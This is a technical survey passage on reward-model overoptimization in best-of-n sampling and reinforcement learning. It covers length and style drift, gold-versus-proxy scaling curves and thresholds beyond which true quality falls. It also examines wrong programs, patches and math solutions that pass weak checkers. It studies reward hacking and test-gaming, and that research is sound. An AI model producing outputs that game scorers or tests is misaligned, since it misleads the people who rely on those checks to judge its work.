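In the dialogue experiments by Gui and colleagues, best-of-8 outputs won most comparisons with the base model's outputs and were close to them in average length. DPO and IPO, which learn from preference pairs, are the training methods noted earlier that nearly doubled the length.

Gui and colleagues say their theory of KL divergence predicts the small length drift they found with best-of-8. But the divergence is the same for every scorer, and always choosing the longest of eight responses would lengthen outputs by 1.42 standard deviations if lengths are normally distributed. The small drift must therefore also depend on the scorer. Gui and colleagues used the DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues later found to favor length. Its scores have a correlation of 0.168 with length on AlpacaEval, so the expected drift at n = 8 is only 0.24 standard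 deviations. The small drift is therefore compatible with the length bias, although the two studies used different base models and prompts.

In one example, a model trained to imitate best-of-8 is asked to list dirty words and refuses in seven words. A model trained with IPO, with a similar win rate of around 85%, takes 55 words and adds that no one understands why some words are offensive. Gui and colleagues explain that training on pairs can cause this difference because the objective constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the better and worse responses, so the model can lower both. The lost probability then moves to other responses, which in their experiments tended to be very long.

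The longest-of-8 rule gives an upper limit on drift, since no way of choosing among eight responses can produce a longer average. Singhal and colleagues measured it with fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B:

| Task | Base model (tokens) | Longest of 8 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web question answering | 100 | 141 | 230 |
| Technical questions | 203 | 249 | 257 |
| Dialogue | 59 | 117 | 94 |

If lengths are roughly normal, a scorer's length drift is the increase from picking the longest of 8 outputs, multiplied by the scorer's correlation with length. For web question answering, a correlation of 0.4 gives an average of about 116 tokens and a correlation of 0.1 gives 104. PPO's 230 tokens are far more than any best-of-8 rule could average.

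Zhao and colleagues report the length of best-of-8 winners under different reward models. The base models were versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on dialogue. With an ordinary reward model, the winners averaged 148 tokens for Qwen and 179 for Gemma. With a reward model trained to ignore length, they averaged 125 and 123, or 16% and 31% shorter. These figures cover only selected outputs, so calculating the drift from the base model would also require the average length of unselected ones. When Zhao and colleagues used the same ordinary reward models to label data for DPO, the trained models' outputs were much longer, at 254 tokens for Qwen and 267 for Gemma.

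### Much larger drift under reinforcement learning

The most dramatic figures for style drift come from reinforcement learning, not from best-of-n. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three of their reward models and counted features in its answers to several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, the reward model trained on English data had the following effect:

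| Feature (average per answer) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,828 | 6,920 |
| Headings | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Bold markers | 3.2 | 15.4 |
| List items | 5.1 | 16.5 |

With the multilingual reward model, length barely changed (1,830 characters) and headings rose only to 1.0, so the scorer largely determined the amount of drift here too.

After training, the model wrote answers much longer than those in the reward model's training data. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a system for writing music as text, the model trained on English preferences also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Best-of-n could average 6,920 characters only if the base model wrote an answer of about that length at least once in every n draws on most prompts.

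### Longer answers can be better

Drift doesn't show that the scorer is making mistakes. If true quality had a correlation of 0.4 with length, a perfect scorer would produce the same drift of 0.71 standard deviations at n = 16 as in the worked example. A solution that shows its steps is longer than a bare answer and may also be more likely to be correct.

Choosing the longest response does not reliably improve quality. Singhal and colleagues used a panel of language-model judges to compare the longest of eight responses with an ordinary one. The longest won 57% of the time on technical questions, 52% on dialogue, where it was nearly twice as long, and 48% on web question answering. The last two rates do not differ significantly from 50%.

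Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that some of the extra length in ordinary best-of-8 winners was useless. With GPT-4 as the judge, winners chosen by the reward model trained to ignore length beat the base model's answers 76.4% of the time for Qwen, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary reward model's longer winners. For Gemma, the figures were 67.8% and 65.8%. These improvements are small, and the extra training may have changed more than the preference for length.

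The reinforcement-learning results are harder to interpret. The model with the very long answers had the best scores, rising from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT-Bench, while the model whose length hardly changed rose to 8.81. But a language model judged both, and such judges can favor long answers. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra sections may help beginners, which is plausible for someone who has never seen ABC notation but less so for a folk musician.

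### Comparing outputs of equal length and style

Comparing outputs of about the same length can separate the effect of length from other changes. Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs from before and after PPO into 20-token length bins, measured the rise in average reward within each bin, and averaged these rises, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. In web question answering, the average rise within bins was only about 2% of the total rise in reward, so nearly all of the total came from longer outputs. The share was 27% in dialogue and 53% on technical questions, where the original answers were already close to the length limit.

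The method needs outputs of both kinds in the same bins, but PPO had left little overlap in two of the three tasks, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. Little overlap is less of a problem for best-of-n. Every winner is a sample from the base model, so a large enough set of ordinary responses to the same prompt will usually include some of about the same length.

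A researcher can look for exploitation by comparing true quality instead of reward. Suppose best-of-512 winners are correct 70% of the time, while ordinary responses of the same length to the same prompts are correct 80% of the time. Then the scorer is favoring incorrect responses for some reason other than length. If both groups are correct 70% of the time, and shorter responses are correct more often, the scorer's preference for longer responses could explain the whole loss in accuracy.

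Matching on several features at once quickly leaves too few responses to compare. If a fifth of ordinary responses match a winner on each of five independent features, only one in 3,125 matches on all five. Rewriting a response in several styles, as in RM-Bench, avoids this shortage, but a rewrite can also change the content.

Matching can also remove real improvements. If a response is better because it includes a check of its answer, the check also makes it longer, and a comparison at equal length will hide part of the benefit. And matching doesn't control for features that nobody counted. Fein and colleagues found that when a user suggests a wrong answer, the reward models favor that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they would otherwise get right. An answer that agrees with the user's mistake can have the same length and formatting as a correct one.

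Changing the scorer gives more direct evidence than matching the outputs. Fein and colleagues identified and removed a direction in each reward model's internal representation that separates long responses from short ones. For DeBERTa, this lowered the length correlation on GSM8K from 0.297 to −0.005 and raised best-of-64 accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. An earlier method, which estimates the effect of length on reward and subtracts it, lowered the correlation to 0.015 but left accuracy at 32.3%. Removing the correlation was therefore not enough by itself to improve selection. Even after Fein and colleagues' correction, DeBERTa's selected outputs were correct only about half as often as those of the other four reward models, so most of its errors must have had causes other than length.

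## How much selection it takes before true quality falls

Finding the n beyond which a scorer's flaws outweigh its benefits requires judging the true quality of thousands of selected responses, which is expensive to do with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. Several later experiments follow their design.

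### A gold reward model and its proxies

Gao and colleagues called the large model, which had 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, and they treated its score as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then used 90% of these pairs to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The base model in the main runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of how to follow instructions.

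For each proxy, they ran best-of-n and plotted the winners' proxy and gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They computed the KL divergence with the standard formula. Using the square root is convenient because scores rise nearly linearly with it.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. A parabola fitted it well:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the base model, α is the initial slope, and β determines how fast the curve bends down. R peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The form then predicted the results of a run up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

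The n at which true quality peaks depends on the proxy, because α and β do. Both change smoothly with the proxy's size, and β is smaller for larger proxies, so their gold scores withstand more selection before they fall. The paper shows the peaks on curves and doesn't list their values, but the parabola makes it easy to work out what a given peak would imply.

| Peak (nats) | n at the peak | n that gives 75% of the best gain | Gain at n = 60,000, as a share of the best |
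|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 3 | −53% |
| 4 | 147 | 6 | 66% |
| 6 | 1,100 | 11 | 92% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few draws. Past the peak, true quality falls slowly as draws are added, because each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws. If true quality peaks at 4 nats, the average winner at n = 60,000 is still much better than an unselected response.

The size of the base model mattered less than the size of the proxy. The 6-billion-parameter base model gained less from selection than the smaller one, presumably because it started from a higher gold score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

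Gao and colleagues discuss several ways in which proxy and gold scores can separate, starting with noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normal. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of gold score. This fraction is below 1 but never negative, so noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly and can't make it fall. (Noise with heavy tails can behave differently.) They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" stops holding. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they didn't examine the winners past the peak to check it.

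### Reinforcement learning at the same divergence

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d). At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement than best-of-n and also less overoptimization. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Training can change a model in many ways that don't affect the reward, and these changes increase the divergence without adding selection pressure.

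When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

The divergence at which a trained model starts to fail therefore can't be used to choose a safe n. Best-of-n may also be unable to reach that divergence in practice, since reaching 30 nats would take about 30 trillion draws.

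### How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

More training pairs improved the proxies in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and their base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 pairs, then tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, enough for about 8 nats of selection.

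They first proved a limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and normal. Let σ be the standard deviation of true reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Then no method of selection can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum limits what a small change to the distribution can achieve. The second depends on the amount of data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the other responses. Once K exceeds the second term, further selection can't raise the limit.

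Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data by finding the n with the highest average gold score for each proxy and fitting that peak gain to a + b√(log M). With noiseless labels and best-of-n, the fit explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 97.2% for the largest. When they drew the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference in gold scores, about a third of the labels changed and the fit explained around 95% or 96% of the variation.

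The evidence for the square root in particular is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as √(log M). The two curves are hard to tell apart because a 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. The results do clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M.

In both studies, gains at first grow with the square root of KL. The 2022 parabola then turns down, while the 2026 limit levels off. The proof uses an ideal proxy whose score is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data. The average proxy score of any selected group then equals its expected true reward, so selecting harder on this proxy can't lower true quality. A fall means that a real proxy gave its top-ranked outputs higher scores than its training data justified. The fits cover only the height of the peak, not how fast quality drops beyond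 it.

### What a turning point requires

Khalaf and colleagues call the point at which true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, it is a value of n. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of base outputs at percentile u of the proxy score. The average true quality of best-of-n winners is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Going from one draw to two changes expected true quality by ∫ Q(u)(2u − 1) du, where Q(u) is the average quality of base outputs at score rank u. This change is positive exactly when quality and score rank are positively correlated across all base outputs. At very large n, only the top ranks matter. Quality therefore rises and then falls when the score is informative overall but misleading at the top. A proxy can be imperfect without causing this fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant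 to every true reward, which is wrong everywhere but still ranks every response correctly.

Khalaf and colleagues' claim that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is too broad. Suppose quality is 0 in the lower half of scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 again up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Average quality is about 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and nearly 1 at n = 100,000, so V(n) has two turning points. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a safer version of the claim. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V does too, so once an additional draw stops helping, no later draw will help. According to the same paper, averaging over easy and hard prompts can produce several turning points even if each prompt has only one.

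Khalaf and colleagues find the threshold by solving

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only when the percentile u is above e^(−1/n). Roughly the top 1/n of scores are above this cutoff, and 63% of the winners come from this group. At the n where true quality starts to fall, a weighted average of quality in this group equals a weighted average of quality below it. Solving for this n requires reliable judgments of true reward for a sample of responses.

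Even a small fraction of exploits, meaning worthless outputs that score highly, can make true quality fall as n grows. Suppose a response's true quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 1% are worthless. Average quality rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.81 at n = 10, then falls to 0.36 at n = 100. More generally, if a fraction ε of outputs are worthless and outscore everything else, average quality peaks near n = 1/√ε. This is well before the 1/ε draws at which one exploit is expected, because past the peak, another draw improves quality too little to offset the added risk of selecting an exploit.

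When answers are simply right or wrong, the spread of scores can determine the turning point. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct one's at roughly

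n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Lowering the larger standard deviation to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000. A small error in measuring a standard deviation can therefore change the estimate a thousandfold. The paper offers the formula only as a rough scale.

### Measured thresholds

Khalaf and colleagues tested their method in an artificial setting and a more realistic one. In the artificial setting, they drew 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt from a small model, Pythia-1.4B. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this reversal covered the top 5% of responses, ordinary best-of-n already selected too strongly at n of about 50. At that n and above, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting gave about 10%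 more true reward.

The realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were very small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise, and an established reward model served as the gold standard. Some runs had a clear threshold beyond which more selection lowered the gold score. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, it was best not to select at all. The threshold therefore depends on the combination of proxy, base model and prompts, and a value measured for one combination may be badly wrong for another.

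In the robot-control experiments described earlier, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that raising n from 30 to 75 in one group of tasks cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased the rate of safety violations from 10% to 18%. They picked this group to illustrate the effect. Over all 60 tasks, n = 75 was still slightly better than no selection (47.0% against 43.8%).

### When best-of-n is the best available method

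Even with a well-tuned n, best-of-n might do worse than some other way of using the same samples and scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for a proxy whose mean squared error over base outputs is ε². They constructed cases in which the shortfall in true reward relative to a good reference policy grows at least in proportion to √(n·ε²).

The square root arises because a large error on rare responses adds little to the mean squared error. If a class of responses makes up 1/n of base outputs, the proxy can be wrong about it by ε√n, and the class will add only ε² to the mean squared error. With ε = 0.01, the error can be 0.1 on one response in 100, or 1 on one response in 10,000. In the proof, the misleading response has a base probability of at least 3/n, so more than 95% of pools of n contain it.

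By this standard, best-of-n is optimal for right-or-wrong rewards if n is well chosen, but not for graded rewards. Huang and colleagues proposed a more complicated method that penalizes large departures from the base model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than this method or needed fewer samples.

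Sriraman and Block argue that the theory had used the wrong measures. Multiplying every proxy score by ten changes the squared error but not the winner. They measure the proxy's error by ε, now the chance that proxy and true reward disagree about which of two random base outputs is better (half-counting ties), and they measure success by win rate. Ignoring constants, the shortfall of best-of-n against any reference policy is then at most

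n · ε · log(1/ε) + (the loss from drawing too few samples)

The first term grows with n because best-of-n can make a misjudged response up to n times as likely, while the second term shrinks. When n balances the two, best-of-n's worst-case guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method that only samples and scores responses.

This explains why a simple method is hard to beat, but it doesn't help much in choosing n. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless once n·ε reaches about 1. For a proxy that misorders 10% of random pairs, this happens at n = 10, long before quality has to fall in practice.

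### Sampling from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block also give a variant whose quality doesn't decline as the number of draws grows. The user chooses a number M, draws n responses, and returns one at random from the top n/M (rounded up) by score. With M = 10 and 1,000 draws, the user picks at random from the best 100. When n is no larger than M, the method is ordinary best-of-n.

The bound on the shortfall now has M·ε in place of n·ε, plus a 1/n term for the error in estimating the cutoff. Taking more draws makes the estimated cutoff for the top tenth more accurate but doesn't make selection more extreme.

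In the earlier case where the top 1% of responses are worthless, the average quality of the responses this method returns with M = 10 settles at about 0.85 when the user draws many responses, while ordinary best-of-1,000 returns a worthless response almost every time. But about 10% of the returned responses are still exploits, because the method stops their share from growing but doesn't identify them. The user also still has to choose M.

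### Are improbable outputs more often exploits?

Sriraman and Block motivate the method by saying that outputs unlikely under the base model are more prone to reward hacking, and they describe the penalty of Huang and colleagues in similar terms. This premise is plausible because developers train and test reward models on typical outputs, so a reward model with a low average error can still make large errors on rare ones. But a reward model could also be accurate on rare outputs and wrong about some common ones.

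The proofs don't assume that improbable strings are worse. Their penalties depend on how much a method multiplies an output's probability, not on how small the original probability was. Top-fraction sampling multiplies the probabilities of two responses with the same score by the same factor, even if one has a surprisal of 50 nats and the other 500. In this theory, "unlikely" fits the sense of belonging to a rare class, here the outputs with very high proxy scores.

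The experiments in earlier sections give little support to the stronger reading. Penalizing surprisal usually failed to improve best-of-n. Penalizing unfamiliar reward-model features helped, but a missing answer marker may account for much of the improvement. A direct test would take base-model outputs for the same prompt, with about the same length and proxy score, and check whether the less probable ones have lower true quality.

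### How often exploits occur among ordinary samples

A fall in true quality shows that exploits are within the base model's ordinary range. Suppose best-of-m is correct more often than best-of-n by a margin s, where n is larger than m. Then in at least a fraction s of pools of n responses, the highest-scoring response among the first m is correct but the highest-scoring response overall is wrong. These pools are ordinary samples from the base model, and each contains a wrong response that outscored a correct one.

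On GSM8K, accuracy under Yu and colleagues' proxy fell by 7.8 percentage points between its peak and n = 512, so in at least 7.8% of pools of 512 the proxy chose a wrong response over a correct one. Best-of-512 multiplies a response's probability by at most 512, so wrong responses that the proxy scores above a correct one make up at least one in 6,600 base outputs, averaged over problems, and could be far more common.

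The position of the peak is less informative than the size of the fall. In the simple model where the top scorers are worthless, a peak at 3 nats (n = 54) corresponds to exploits in about one output in 3,000, and a peak at 5 nats (n = 400) to one in 160,000.

These frequencies rule out text that the base model would practically never write, but they don't determine whether the exploits look garbled or plausible. Either kind of text could be selected at n = 512 even if the model produces it only once in 5,000 responses. The overoptimization curves contain only average scores, so they can't be used to tell which kind was selected.

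Gao and colleagues print the answers that a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Winning answer, in summary | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something full of holes is for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
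| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado is a swirling cloud full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole is a hole drilled to explore a deposit | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The strangest text in the table is the unselected response. The winners from n = 100 onward are fluent sentences in the style of an encyclopedia, though they are poor answers to a riddle. This is one question put to a small, early model, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions don't follow the average trend. The gold model, which is the standard for true quality in these curves, also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it can score a fluent wrong answer above the right one.

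## What wrong code and mathematics look like when a checker accepts them

Programs are easier to grade than answers to riddles, because a short set of tests can select programs and a much longer set can then show which of those are wrong. A program that passes the short set but fails the long one is a false positive, and therefore an exploiting output. The correct programs that passed the same short tests are a natural comparison group. Every accepted program has the same score, so a difference between the two groups can't come from selection for higher scores, as it often can in comparisons that use a reward model.

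### Resampling until the tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a procedure that draws programs one at a time and returns the first that passes the checker. Best-of-n with a pass/fail score is nearly the same. Neither procedure changes the relative probabilities of the passing programs, so for a given task the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones is the same at every n. If 30% of a model's programs are correct and another 10% are wrong but pass, a quarter of the accepted programs are wrong whether n is 1 or 1,000.

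A pass/fail checker therefore doesn't produce the fall in true quality described in the last section. In this example, the chance of getting a correct program keeps rising from 30% toward 75% as n grows. More draws do harm only if a wrong program is worse than no program.

Stroebl and colleagues used two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs with the original tests and identified false positives with the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Removing tasks with inconsistent tests left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. The base models ranged from small open ones, such as CodeGen, Code Llama and Mistral 7B, through the Llama 3.1 and Command families to GPT-4o. Most generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

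Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For several models this share was so high that a single attempt by GPT-4o was correct more often than their accepted programs, so no number of draws could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The wrong programs were accepted largely on tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

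The paper shows most false-positive rates only in charts, but its appendix lists values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model's programs were correct 87% of the time on the easier 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the other 42%. The original tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. If they accepted wrong programs at the same rate on easy and hard tasks, the chance that an accepted program is wrong depends strongly on how many draws it took to find.

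| Draw on which a program first passed | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 or later | 63% |

The chance that an accepted program is wrong rises with the number of failed attempts, because the easy tasks drop out after a draw or two and leave tasks on which wrong programs pass more often than correct ones. The number of failed attempts can therefore be a better warning than anything in the program's text. The rising chance of error also limits how many draws are worthwhile. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the paper's main comparison, even when the computation needed for each draw was ignored.

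### Eleven accepted programs

Stroebl and colleagues sampled false positives at random from all the models to see what the errors were. They report ten in the text, five from each benchmark, but print eleven in the appendix.

| Task | Model | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Return the positive numbers in a list | CodeGen | Turns 2.5 into 2 |
| Write out the numbers from 0 to n | CodeGen | Too slow when n is large |
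| Sort number words | Code Llama 7B | Drops repeated words |
| Measure the depth of nested parentheses | Code Llama 7B | Mishandles an empty input |
| Keep and sort strings of even length | CodeT5+ 16B | Raises an error on an empty list |
| Find words of at least four characters | GPT-3.5 | Keeps the period in "long." |
| Count the substrings of a string | Command | Counts too many when a letter repeats |
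| Split a string into characters | Command Light | Drops everything except letters |
| Count pairs of numbers with an even XOR | Llama 3.1 8B | Counts identical pairs only once |
| Check whether words follow a pattern | GPT-3.5 | Reportedly fails on repeated elements |
| Subtract the first odd number from the first even one | GPT-3.5 | Loses the minus sign |

The first program has one line after its header, `return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]`. Its only error is the call to `int`, and it still gives the right answer for any list of whole numbers, which is all the original tests contained. Its likelihood, length and embedding should all be close to those of a correct solution.

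Some of the eleven programs are only debatably wrong. The task description doesn't specify whether a period belongs to a word, and Stroebl and colleagues note that many tasks are ambiguous about cases such as an empty list. The slow program would pass with a longer time limit. The program for matching words to patterns appears to be a standard one-to-one check, so the stricter test may be at fault. But at least six are plainly wrong, and their mistakes are the kind beginners make.

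### Code quality

Stroebl and colleagues also measured style. They asked the models to write 50 programs for each HumanEval task under each of four instructions:

- use camelCase names, such as `wordCount`
- use snake_case names, such as `word_count`
- keep lines under 70 characters and functions under 30 lines
- comment every line

Among programs that passed the original tests, the incorrect ones followed the instruction less often than the correct ones, for all four instructions and every model tested.

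The paper shows the size of these gaps only in charts, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 10% of correct programs and 20% of false positives break a naming rule. A violation then doubles the odds that a program is a false positive. If 16% of accepted programs are wrong, as in the first row of the earlier table, a violation raises the chance that a program is wrong to 28%. False positives would have to break the rule more than five times as often as correct programs for a violation to make an error more likely than not. Rates of 10% and 20% are too close to classify a single program reliably, but about 200 programs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference between the groups.

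Breaking one of these rules also doesn't make a program look strange. One of GPT-4o's programs failed the camelCase test because of a single variable named `str_num`. Python programmers normally write names that way, so a program that uses snake_case is, if anything, more typical than one that follows the instruction.

Task difficulty may explain part of the difference. Hard tasks produce more false positives and may also need longer programs, with more names and more lines to comment. The paper doesn't describe matching the two groups by task. It also leaves out programs that failed the original tests, so the comparison can't show whether false positives are less tidy than ordinary wrong programs.

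### An audit of accepted patches

Short functions leave little room for anything unusual. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined larger pieces of work from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks built from real software projects. The model gets a project's code and a problem report, and it writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check the patch. The base model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model working as an agent that can run commands.

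The audit covered 1,854 distinct passing patches, drawn from eight attempts at each of 512 tasks. It used this procedure:

1. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled each patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. They saw the problem report and the relevant code but not the hidden tests or the project's own fix.
2. A model that called a patch incorrect also had to write a counterexample, a short script meant to expose the error.
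3. The auditors ran the script on the original code, on the project's fix and on the patch.
4. They counted the patch as a false positive only if both models had called it incorrect and the script's output was the same for the original code and the project's fix but different for the patch.

By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were false positives. Both models labeled 36.6% correct, and the remaining 37.3% were undetermined. The true rate of wrong patches is probably well above 26%, because the rule detects only patches that break something that worked before. A patch that fixes half of the reported problem and breaks nothing can't be counted as a false positive. The two models often disagreed, with Claude labeling 705 patches incorrect and GPT 1,088.

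The confirmed errors tend to be omissions. In one task from the data library pandas, a patch passed every original test but ignored an existing option named `into`. Five of the six distinct passing patches for that task were false positives, as were five of the seven for a task from pydantic, a library that checks data formats.

Two of the authors then judged a random sample of patches without seeing the labels or using AI. Of 15 false positives, one author called 10 incorrect and the other called 12. Of 15 patches that both models had labeled correct, each author called one incorrect. So an expert who is asked whether a patch is correct can often find the error, though the sample is so small that 10 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 88%. Some of the disagreements with the labels may be errors the expert missed, and others may be changes in behavior the expert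 considered harmless. The sample also didn't include undetermined patches, which are probably the hardest to judge.

False positives made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty, and 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch had at least one false positive. In HumanEval, by contrast, false positives were concentrated on hard tasks. But Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how many of the eight attempts passed the tests, so a task with loose tests counts as easy even if most of its passing patches are wrong.

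The hidden tests also rejected correct fixes. Before the audit of passing patches, Zhang and colleagues found at least one test with this fault in 55% of the tasks they had judged. In one task, the problem report described a change to one function, but a test also required the same change to a second function that was not in the report. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 made the requested change and failed. The only attempt that passed had changed both functions. Resampling until the tests pass would return this kind of patch, which is rare for the model but not wrong, so a faulty checker can select outputs that are unusual but not bad.

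### Inputs that expose the error

Tests miss many wrong programs because a wrong program may agree with a correct one on nearly every input. If it fails on one input in 1,000, 64 random inputs will miss the error 94% of the time.

In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared random inputs with targeted ones on programming-contest problems. Their selection rule runs every candidate program on each input, gives a vote to each program in the largest group with matching outputs, and returns the program with the most votes. In a first experiment with 64 candidates per problem, 16 inputs from the official USA Computing Olympiad tests worked much better than 64 random ones.

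Ma and colleagues then trained a model to find useful inputs. It gets a problem and two candidate programs, runs code to study their behavior, and writes a generator for an input on which their outputs differ. The candidates came from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model trained to reason before answering. On the Olympiad problems, picking a candidate at random gave 62.8% accuracy. Voting raised this to 70.2% with 512 random inputs and to 74.5% with 512 targeted inputs. Across five benchmarks, the advantage of targeted over random inputs ranged from 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points. These figures measure how well the inputs help select a program, and Ma and colleagues don't report how many accepted programs were false positives.

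They do work through one false positive in detail. The problem gives a list of numbers and allows the solver to remove two neighboring numbers at a time, scoring the difference between them. The goal is the highest possible total. Two programs passed all of the benchmark's tests, but they gave different answers for this list:

98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96

The correct answer is 159, from removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79. The other program printed 167. Tracing its code shows that it paired 98 with 2 and 25 with 96, for differences of 96 and 71. Those pairs aren't neighbors, because the program never removed the 77 and the 79 between them. This mistake can arise only when the list has an odd length, and even then the program's answer may be right.

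An input of just seven two-digit numbers exposes the error, but someone has to know to try it. The wrong program looks like a competent contest solution. It is shorter than the correct one and reuses a function where the correct program repeats a block of code. This is only one case, but it shows that a false positive can be at least as tidy as a correct program.

### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

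In mathematics, the usual weak checker compares the final answer with an answer key and ignores the steps. A solution with invalid steps and a matching answer will pass. (The laundry solution that ranked first under a reward model had the reverse problem, since most of its steps were sound and its answer was wrong.)

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 GSM8K problems. They read 105 of the solutions whose final answers matched the key, three from each of 35 problems, to measure how often the reasoning was invalid.

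| Share of the model's answers that match the key | Problems in this range | Solutions read | Invalid reasoning | Error in the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 5 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the 105 solutions reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. This proportion overstates the average because the sample has a larger share of hard problems than the benchmark does. After weighting each range by its number of problems, about 3% of accepted solutions would be unsound if a user resampled until the answer matched the key. This estimate is rough because there were so few invalid solutions.

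The three remaining solutions all came from one problem whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, never produced the key's answer in 10,000 attempts, while the smaller model sometimes did. When the key is wrong, the checker can accept only wrong answers. These may be very rare among the model's outputs but can still read like ordinary mistakes in a word problem.

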